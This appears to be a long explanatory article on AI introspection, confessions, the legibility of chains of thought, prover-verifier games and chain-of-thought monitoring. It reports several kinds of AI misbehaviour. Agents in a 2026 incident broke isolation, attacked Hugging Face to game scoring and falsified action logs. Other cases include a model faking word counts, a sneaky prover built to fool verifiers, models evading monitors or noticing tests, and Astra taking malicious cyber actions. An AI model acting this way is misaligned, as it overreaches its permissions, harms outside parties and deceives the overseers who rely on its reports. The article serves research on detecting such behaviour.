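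Their control questions give further reason for caution. At one of the better settings, Qwen with an injected concept answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than either, so a general tendency to answer yes clearly explains some of the effect, but not all of it. In smaller models, this tendency may explain the whole effect. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injections raised the probability of "yes" by the same amount for control questions as for questions about injected thoughts.

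Training also affects what models report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B, before any training as an assistant, reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Another model, OLMo, could tell the difference only after its developers had trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern that Gemma's assistant version uses to refuse requests, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

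A model may therefore have information about its own state that its training discourages it from reporting. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed the "yes". For these simple disturbances, at least some failures to report come from training rather than a lack of access to the information.

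Singh and colleagues question whether even the successful reports are about internal states. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's original pattern, often classified these trials as injections too. When given "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish the prompts from injections. Both models may simply be reacting to anything unusual. But Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could observe its own state correctly and still not know whether a prompt or an injection had caused it.

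Other researchers have asked models where the injection is instead of asking a yes-or-no question. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models located an injection among ten positions more often than the 10% expected by chance. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them and asked which it was. With a strong injection at the earliest layer, the finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. When they moved the injection six layers later, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

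A model can get this high score without any general ability to inspect itself, because a strong disturbance leaves an easily found trace that the model can learn to report. Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activity when it was about to answer. The probe succeeded 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights.

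None of these experiments tests whether a model can explain its ordinary reasoning. To describe its addition correctly, Haiku would have had to report the two parallel paths behind its answer, which is much harder than reporting that something odd happened during sentence four. Current models have some access to some of their internal states, at least when a researcher makes the signal strong, but nobody has shown that they can observe the steps they take to reach an answer.

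### Rewarding honest reports

If training discourages a model from reporting information it has, a different reward might lead the model to report it. OpenAI has tried this with confessions, which its paper *How confessions can keep language models honest* defines as a second output, separate from the main answer. A confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties.

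*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty, and that admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the main answer. It argues that honesty should then be the easiest strategy, even if the model that judges confessions can be fooled. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task on which a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. A false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an admission that points to the trick is easy to write and check. If such an admission earns the reward more than half the time, the model does better by confessing.

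OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task required sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. In one letter, it put "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers, but with the same judge, the confessions became nearly 100% accurate.

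The researchers also used tests unlike those in training, each with its own definition of bad behaviour, and had a separate model check whether the confession admitted to it. Training made clear admissions much more common overall, with one apparent exception, a test of whether models deliberately underperform. In most of the missed cases on that test, which the researchers describe as borderline, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so on purpose.

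Models are also less likely to confess when they broke an instruction out of confusion, since they cannot report a mistake they have not detected. A confession answers the questions in its format, so it may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. When OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect the influence of hints and biases, the monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped.

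It is also unclear whether confessions involve introspection. A model could write an accurate confession by rereading its answer as an outsider would, for example by counting the words in a sentence. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may do better than an outsider because it can draw on the internal activity behind its own answer. They had not yet tested this by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. Confessions are useful either way, but only greater accuracy about its own answers would suggest that they reveal reasoning the model did not write down.

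### Translating internal activity into text

In another approach, researchers record the model's internal activity and train a language model to describe it in words. Anthropic describes one version, called Activation Oracles, as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Someone could ask such a tool what the activity at a certain point represents, even if the original model wrote nothing about it.

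To check a translation, researchers need cases in which they already know the answer. Concept injection can provide such cases. If researchers add the pattern for "bread" to a model's activity, an accurate tool should report bread. The tool should also beat a predictor that sees only the text, which can be hard. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before any layer had processed them, and these matched or beat the models. A translation tool could likewise appear to read a model's activity while mostly guessing from the prompt.

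A tool that reads a model's activity can still give a false picture of its reasoning. Rubin and colleagues' probe found the disturbed sentence in networks that could not yet answer the question, so information can be present in the activity without the model using it. If a professor's opinion appears in the tool's translation, researchers would have to change that part of the activity and see whether the answer changes to find out whether the opinion affected it. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of test when they replaced Haiku's "6 plus 9" component. Because the tool is a language model, it may also fill gaps with something plausible, as Qwen did with its apples.

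How much these errors matter depends on the use. A tool that scans a model's activity for signs of trouble can be useful despite occasional errors if someone checks what it flags. But a person given a translation as the explanation of a single answer would usually have no way to check it.

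## Whether people can follow what a model writes

An accurate account of a model's reasoning is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. How legible a text is depends on who is reading it and why. A chess player can replay a whole game from entries such as "Nf3", which mean nothing to anyone who hasn't learned the notation. The player can also use these entries to check that the moves were legal, but can learn little from them about why anyone made those moves.

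The purpose of explaining an answer is usually to help the reader catch mistakes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) says the reader should understand the explanation well enough to spot any error in it, but the study measured only whether people could tell valid solutions from invalid ones in 45 seconds. The reader can also be another AI system. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues that developers should assess a model's reasoning partly by its effect on weaker models, which may have to monitor the stronger one or learn from it.

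Legibility is independent of faithfulness, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | The price of the eggs, if the false line about a dozen really led to the wrong total | Haiku's account of carrying the 1, a method it did not use |
| Hard to follow | A printout of every number inside Haiku as it added 36 and 59 | A page of jargon that leaves out the hint that decided the answer |

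Improving one property can damage the other. For example, to turn the printout of Haiku's activity into a readable paragraph, someone would have to choose what mattered and leave out nearly everything else.

### Claudish

In 2026, many users of coding agents complained that they could no longer understand what the agents told them. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software, running commands and reading the results with little supervision. People nicknamed the agents' style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models, although other companies' agents write similarly. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes the style as very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary. Typical expressions include "gated on" (dependent on) and "load-bearing" (essential).

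One programmer had already told Claude to write plainer English when it advised him on a system that takes measurements and sends alerts. Claude called its proposal a real "fleet-storm collapse". It wrote that when most of the fleet degraded together in one cycle, the system should emit a single incident marked as probably "measurement-side" instead of N incidents. This seems to mean that if most of the devices report problems at the same time, the measurements themselves are probably wrong, so the system should send one alert about all of them instead of a separate one for each.

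The plain version is hardly longer than Claude's, so brevity only partly explains why Claude's is hard to follow. "Fleet storm" looks like a label that Claude made up while working and never explained. Readers could take "collapse" to mean that the equipment has failed, when it apparently refers to merging many alerts into one.

Deng built a translator that turns such text into ordinary English, along with a dictionary of common expressions. The translator runs on ProgramAsWeights, his research group's project for turning a written description of a task into a small neural network that can run on a person's own computer. It received more than a million views on the social network X, which suggests that many people recognised the problem but does not show how well the translations work. A translator that sees only the finished message can explain "gated on", but it would have to guess the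 meaning of a label that the agent invented hours earlier.

Most of the vocabulary already exists, however. Deng found that many of the words came from established technical fields he did not know well, and he points out that Claude can draw on precise terms from many communities at once, which no individual could. An expert in one of those fields may therefore recognise half of a sentence and still be unable to follow it. Readers can learn the style with practice, and Deng has caught himself describing things as "byte-identical", but this takes time and leaves readers with the work of making the text legible.

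Machine-written explanations can also be hard to follow because they are too long. In Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), a programmer reports that they can no longer understand the titles and descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The newsletter contrasts "Bumped dependencies", which any programmer would understand to mean that someone has updated the outside software a program relies on, with a 27-word version about a scheduled refresh and ongoing maintenance practices. It accepts that jargon is a useful shortcut between people with the same level of understanding, but argues that problems start when a machine produces both jargon and long explanations for readers whose knowledge differs.

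Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, warns that after long conversations or many uses of other software, the model can produce dense shorthand full of arrows, overly technical phrasing and references to thinking that the user never saw. The guide suggests an instruction that allows shorthand while the model is working but asks it to write its final summary for someone who has seen none of that work. It also asks the model to keep text short by leaving out details that would not change what the reader does next, rather than by writing in fragments.

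Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports similar complaints from people who used Mythos 5 before its release. They found its writing dense and hard to follow in places, and said it gave fewer unprompted explanations of what it was doing. Anthropic adds that some of these users' feedback did not match its own measurements.

Explanations for why agents write like this are still mostly conjecture. The best-supported one is that they work for a long time without a human reader. Anthropic's guide describes the problem in those conditions, but that is only an association, and some users have seen the style in a model's first reply.

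A related idea is that an agent working over many steps names the problems it finds in its notes to itself, then uses those names in a message to someone who has never seen them. Anthropic's suggested instruction seems to be based on this idea, since it tells the model that the reader doesn't share the vocabulary it built up while working. The idea fits "fleet storm" well, but neither the guide nor the system card reports an experiment that tests it.

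Other users think the cause is training on code and software tools. If the reward depends on whether a program works, it does little to encourage a clear description of the program. This fits the earlier point that rewarding correct answers does not specifically keep a chain of thought readable. For Claude, the explanation remains a guess, because Anthropic has not published enough about its training to check it.

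There is experimental evidence that reasoning about graders also influences how the model writes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes reasons about whether something is grading its work, almost always without putting this into words. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to reduce this reasoning, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. One effect of this reasoning is that the model stresses how well it is following its instructions, which might explain some of the padding in its messages but probably not the compressed jargon.

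### Strange wording in private reasoning

Unclear messages to users are a different problem from strange wording in the chain of thought, which a model writes for itself. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners without some of those safeguards. Developers who use either one receive only summaries of its reasoning, so the system card's findings about raw reasoning concern text that users do not normally see but that Anthropic's researchers and monitoring systems have to interpret.

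Anthropic reports that this reasoning is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. It is usually readable, though full of jargon or written in clipped phrases. In rare cases, passages are almost completely illegible.

The clearest cases came from training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's attempts at training tasks and used other Claude models to summarise them. Researchers then reviewed the summaries and related records. In a few kinds of task, the model's reasoning became illegible during long attempts, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The model typically returned to normal language shortly before it replied to a person or used a tool.

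The most extreme example was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in understandable language, but in most of the long attempts its reasoning gradually became incomprehensible. The published extract is mostly card symbols, arrows and words joined by hyphens, with skull emojis, a German curse and a drawn-out "AARGH" among them.

A reader can still work out some of the extract. The model appears to be tracking which cards have to wait in temporary spaces, and it marks the spaces as full when three cards are waiting. At one point it lists four cards that would all have to wait at once and adds four skulls, presumably because that line of play is impossible. Someone who knew the puzzle well might recover more. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a short commentary on this extract, tentatively concludes that the writing is closer to compression than to a new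 language. That seems right for the passage about the four cards, but understanding one step does not show that the rest has a meaning or that the model relied on it.

Compression does not explain every case. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* cites OpenAI's o3, which learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. Repeating a word is inefficient, so the commenter suspects that the model's language drifted because training did not reward it for writing as people do. This explanation is also conjecture. The two explanations would call for different remedies, because a reader could learn to expand a compressed note but might find no meaning to recover in words that had drifted.

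Anthropic also measured illegible reasoning outside training. In about 2,900 test sessions, one AI model put Mythos 5 through varied scenarios and another scored its behaviour. Illegible reasoning was clearly more common in Mythos 5 than in the three earlier models compared (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6). In a mild example, Mythos 5 inserted the Chinese word for "prove" into an English sentence about a backup file.

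The same sessions provide some evidence that legibility and faithfulness can change separately. Mythos 5's reasoning had become harder to read, but the model produced about as much unfaithful reasoning as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and much less than Sonnet 4.6. The test counted reasoning as unfaithful if it would give a reader the wrong expectations about what the model then told the user, or if what the model told the user would give the wrong expectations about the reasoning. This is a narrower idea of faithfulness than whether the reasoning matches the model's internal computation.

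It is unclear whether Anthropic accepted this loss in exchange for something else. The company asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the safety findings with internal discussions, and published the resulting review. The review lists reasoning legibility among the areas where Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models. According to the review, Anthropic had expected some of these declines as likely results of decisions to improve the model in other ways, but the review does not identify which declines. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

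*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, but wrote their answers in coherent prose. The reasoning of the Claude models of the time was notably more legible.

The result for R1 may be partly due to how the researchers ran the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the test on science questions with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original test, and no response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original responses scored above 7. Because the scores differed so much between the two hosts, a single measurement of a downloadable model is weak evidence of how legible its reasoning normally is.

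### Training a model to be checkable

If training for correct answers can make a model's writing harder to follow, developers could try rewarding text that a reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2024 with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained only to reach correct answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each question in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the highly trained model as on those from less trained versions. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could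 not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

The alternative was a prover-verifier game. The prover is a strong model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much weaker model that estimates whether they are correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pre-training. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some correct and some incorrect. Since the researchers know the answers, they can train the verifier to score the correct solutions higher.
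2. The researchers assign the prover one of two roles. A "helpful" prover has to write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover has to write an incorrect one that does so.
3. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever succeeds in each role.
4. The prover's new solutions, including the tricks that worked, go into the verifier's training material. The next round then starts again from the original versions of both models.

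The sneaky role stops the verifier from accepting solutions that merely look correct. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer is 45. After the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 equals 36, which is easy to spot. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in that solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

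The reward in step 3 depends on how a solution compares with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If *V* is the verifier's score and *V*′ is that score minus the group's average, then

reward = *V*′ if *V*′ is above zero and the solution fits the role

reward = −*V*′ if *V*′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role

reward = −1 if *V*′ is zero or below

Suppose that a helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores at 6, 2, 2 and 2. The average is 3, so *V*′ is 3 for the top solution and −1 for each of the others. The top solution earns 3 if it is correct and loses 3 if it is not. The others each lose 1, even if they are correct. A correct solution therefore earns a reward only if the verifier scores it above average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this design because they found that a reward that put correctness first made progress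 less stable.

They also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier regardless of whether the answer was right. The prover could then learn to convince the verifier while getting more than 80% of the problems wrong.

With the full game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, while the prover solved substantially more problems. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that solutions that fool a small model can also fool a hurried person. The finding about the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

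A weak model can therefore stand in for a human reader to some extent, but its strength matters. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

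The experiment covered one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, which its method needs for training. The experiment also required a written justification, which some tasks do not readily allow. People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to explain how. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether a reader can verify the solution, so a legible solution need not be faithful to how the model arrived at it.

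### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. By OpenAI's account, the game achieved half the improvement that training for correctness alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. On those figures, people had clearer solutions to check, but twice as many were wrong.

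Part of the loss may arise because the prover used the same written solution to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. The best way to find an answer may not be the clearest way to present it. Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might be too pessimistic for this reason. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. This would also avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought, which they feared might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

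Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver to give correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution in a form that a weaker verifier could check, and it had to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong. A sneaky version of the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one, while the verifier learned to tell the two apart.

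Keeping a wrong answer is dangerous because a skilled translator could make the solver's mistakes look convincing. To discourage this, Kim and Lee adjusted the reward so that a more convincing proof raised the translator's reward when the solver was right, but an unusually convincing one lowered it when the solver was wrong.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, so the tax was almost zero. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time, and the starting model 9.6%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but this measures only whether the two answers match.

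The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of separating the two jobs. The ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. Their models were also small and several years old, with a solver based on Llama 2. The experiment is good evidence that a system can keep its accuracy while a second model rewrites its solutions. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them any better.

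A reader can check the proof in a translated solution to see whether the answer is right, but the translation is weaker evidence of how the solver found it. The translator's reward depends on the final answer and the verifier's score, so it could replace the solver's method with a tidier one without lowering its reward.

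## Whether overseers can spot problems in written reasoning

Someone overseeing an AI system often worries about misconduct, whereas a person checking a written proof wants to know whether the answer is right. An AI system can reach a right answer through misconduct. For example, a coding agent might pass every test by tampering with the tests, and it would report success in its final message whether or not it had done so. But if it had considered the tampering in its chain of thought, an overseer could find out by reading it.

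Monitorability is how reliably a given overseer can spot problems in a model's written reasoning. This overseer, or monitor, is usually another language model, since agents write far more than people could read. Li and colleagues add a baseline to the definition. They call a behaviour monitorable for a given kind of monitor if that monitor detects it more accurately than a simple alternative does, on cases held back for the test. It therefore means little to call a model monitorable without naming the monitor, the behaviour and the baseline. For example, a monitor that catches most cheating in code may be no better than guesswork at noticing flattery.

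### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds. In an intervention test, which resembles the hint tests for faithfulness, researchers change something in the model's situation, and the monitor has to work out from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. A process test uses a task with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, researchers can reliably establish a fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated, and the monitor has to predict that fact from the model's reasoning or actions.

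OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called G-mean², which is the product of two rates:

G-mean² = share of real cases that the monitor flags × share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone

Suppose an agent cheats in 20 of 1,000 coding tasks. A monitor flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 honest attempts. It catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the tasks, but its score would be 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging everything also scores zero, and flagging at random scores 0.25 at best.

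The main finding was that, in almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But results varied with the behaviour, and monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users too much.

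OpenAI also followed two of its frontier training runs to see whether reinforcement learning made the models harder to monitor. Monitorability rose in the early steps and did not fall much afterwards. The researchers warn that these are only two data points and that much more training could have a different effect.

Model size also affected monitorability. The researchers trained a family of models whose pre-training computation spanned a hundredfold range, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often roughly match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. This may be because a larger network can do more of the work internally for each token it writes. The smaller model needs more computing power to write its longer reasoning, or gives up a little ability. OpenAI calls this trade-off the monitorability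 tax. The researchers trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

A monitor can also get more to read by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it made meaningful use of a hint. This generally improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, without the new chain of thought behind it. OpenAI concludes that the models' replies left out information that their reasoning revealed. This fits its finding that confessions often helped monitors less than the chain of thought did.

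These tests become less reliable as models improve, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and a model that rarely misbehaves provides few cases for judging a monitor. OpenAI can still test monitors on harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used, but it does not know how well those scores predict whether a monitor would catch real misconduct.

### How monitorability differs from faithfulness

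Li and colleagues describe two experiments in which a monitor's success or failure did not show whether the reasoning it read was faithful.

In the first, the reasoning model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Three OpenAI models then voted as a jury on whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the majority deciding. Each juror was given the code, the model's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer. On 59 held-out cases, the jury's verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "correct".

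In one of its mistakes, the jury unanimously accepted a false explanation from DeepSeek-14B about null characters, which mark the end of a text in the C programming language. DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters in the middle of a text would make the program underestimate the text's length, reserve too little memory and write past the end of that memory. This is wrong because the instructions that measure the text and the ones that copy it all stop at the same null character. If the text is "abcd", the program reserves nine places, enough for two copies and a final null. If there is a null after "ab", the program reserves only five places but also copies only "ab" each time, so everything still fits.

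The task does not seem to have been too hard to judge, because two people who labelled the analyses agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either of them. The jury was also lenient, marking only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect across DeepSeek-14B and two other models. But when Li and colleagues required it to quote evidence from the code, it accepted almost nothing as correct.

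Unfaithful reasoning cannot explain this failure, because a juror with the reference answer can judge an analysis without knowing whether the model reasoned that way. Li and colleagues found some evidence that the written reasoning corresponded to activity inside DeepSeek-14B. When they suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference is modest, and they do not claim that the reasoning was faithful. They expect newer models to make better jurors, so this jury's 42% should not be treated as a general limit on monitoring.

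The second experiment, a hint test, had the opposite result. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek-14B that an expert favoured a wrong option. For example, the model correctly answered that Pope Urban II's comments on Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage, then switched to trade routes when told that a Stanford professor preferred that answer. A monitor given 22 cases, half of them with switched answers, classified every one correctly.

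But the monitor could have scored 22 out of 22 without reading the reasoning. It had the correct answer to each question, and the final answer was the hinted one in every switched case and the correct one in every other case. The perfect score is therefore no evidence that the chain of thought helped, and it does not establish that the reasoning was faithful. Most of the chains mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to find a particular place in the network where the expert's remark took effect all failed. The effect may be spread across the network, or the methods may have been too weak to find it.

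Li and colleagues apply this to a university that wants to audit an AI tutor. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor in similar cases to flag answers swayed by an appeal to authority, but it could not present the tutor's chain of thought to students as an explanation of how the tutor reached its answer.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved and why. The three described their findings in *Brief independent investigation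 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The investigators had the messages that agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw chains of thought. The agents' actions showed that they had broken into another company's systems, but their reasoning was much better evidence of their motives. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% seemed to want mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts, the more obvious motive. Many had concluded that their assigned task was impossible and hoped to find a way to get credit for it anyway.

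The chains of thought also helped to rule out a misunderstanding. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. A few had ethical doubts, and one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. An overseer who saw only the actions would have had trouble telling whether the agents had misunderstood their instructions or knowingly ignored them.

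Agents had falsified entries in the record of actions in at least 96 transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their chains of thought. The investigators were not sure why, but one possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so the models had not learned to adapt it to whoever might read it.

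Although the reasoning was readable, there was too much for people to read in full. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the material, and these produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong or hard to understand. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, so its percentages are approximate. They also could not work out what some passages of raw reasoning meant.

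The reasoning helped explain the attack more than it had helped prevent it. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring chains of thought offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one transcript is not the same as raising useful alerts across millions.

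The arithmetic supports his point about the difficulty. The monitor in the earlier example had a respectable score of 0.72, but it raised about six false alarms for every real case of cheating. If serious misconduct were a hundred times rarer, there would be about 600 false alarms for every real case. This is a reason to build better monitors and rank their alerts by seriousness, but it does not make the chain of thought useless. Monitors that see only actions have the same problem. After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal use of its next model with access to tools, including tests and training.

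Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, was more worried about the future than about this case. He wrote in a post on X that the difficulty of understanding such incidents seems to be growing faster than the help from better AI models. He added that the investigators had been lucky in some ways, including that the agents reasoned and communicated in natural language. In future, almost all of that reasoning may take place in a network's internal activity. Investigators would then need tools that translate this activity into text to learn much of what they learned here by reading.

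### A better-aligned model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned (more likely to behave as its developers intend) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable.

The evidence for better alignment includes a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks at OpenAI. The company replayed each conversation up to a certain point, then let Astra and Sol continue it while another model simulated the responses of their software tools. A monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, and flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

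However, in OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, Astra's chain of thought was less likely than those of earlier models to contain evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI tests monitors that see only the chain of thought, only actions and outputs, or everything, and uses the last kind in practice. When told to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, although OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that the model can do without written reasoning.

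The range of tasks that models can do without a chain of thought has grown. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing one, the model could still do many more tasks than earlier models could, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought, meaning the length of task it can manage, may have increased about tenfold. On such tasks, a monitor has little to examine except the model's actions.

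Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. The news site Forkast reports 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra on this measure. A chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot easily adjust it for a reader, so harmless-looking text from Astra is weaker evidence than the same text from Sol. Greater control does not prove that a model uses it to hide anything.

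The fall in monitorability makes the improvement in alignment harder to interpret, because some of the evidence for that improvement comes from monitors. A monitor may flag a model less often because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, so that its 73 flags represented about 91 real cases. If Astra had misbehaved just as often but the monitor had caught only 37% of the cases, the monitor would have raised the same 34 flags.

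Such a large drop in detection is unlikely for obvious actions. OpenAI says that a monitor could recognise many kinds of severe misconduct from actions alone. For example, a monitor can detect that a model deleted data whatever the model wrote about it. Some of the other evidence also doesn't depend on a monitor reading the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The problem is greater for misconduct that looks like an honest mistake. If a model does badly on safety research, its actions may not show whether it did so deliberately.

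Written reasoning may also fail to show that a model suspects it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained Astra's lower number of serious flags, OpenAI removed every task in which either model had expressed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer. But that check also relies on the chain of thought, so a task would have stayed in the comparison if Astra recognised the test without writing so. Apollo found even higher rates of awareness in its own tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

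Astra's record is good, but with exceptions. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of simulated cybersecurity exercises when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. With a clearer prohibition, this fell to 2 of 500.

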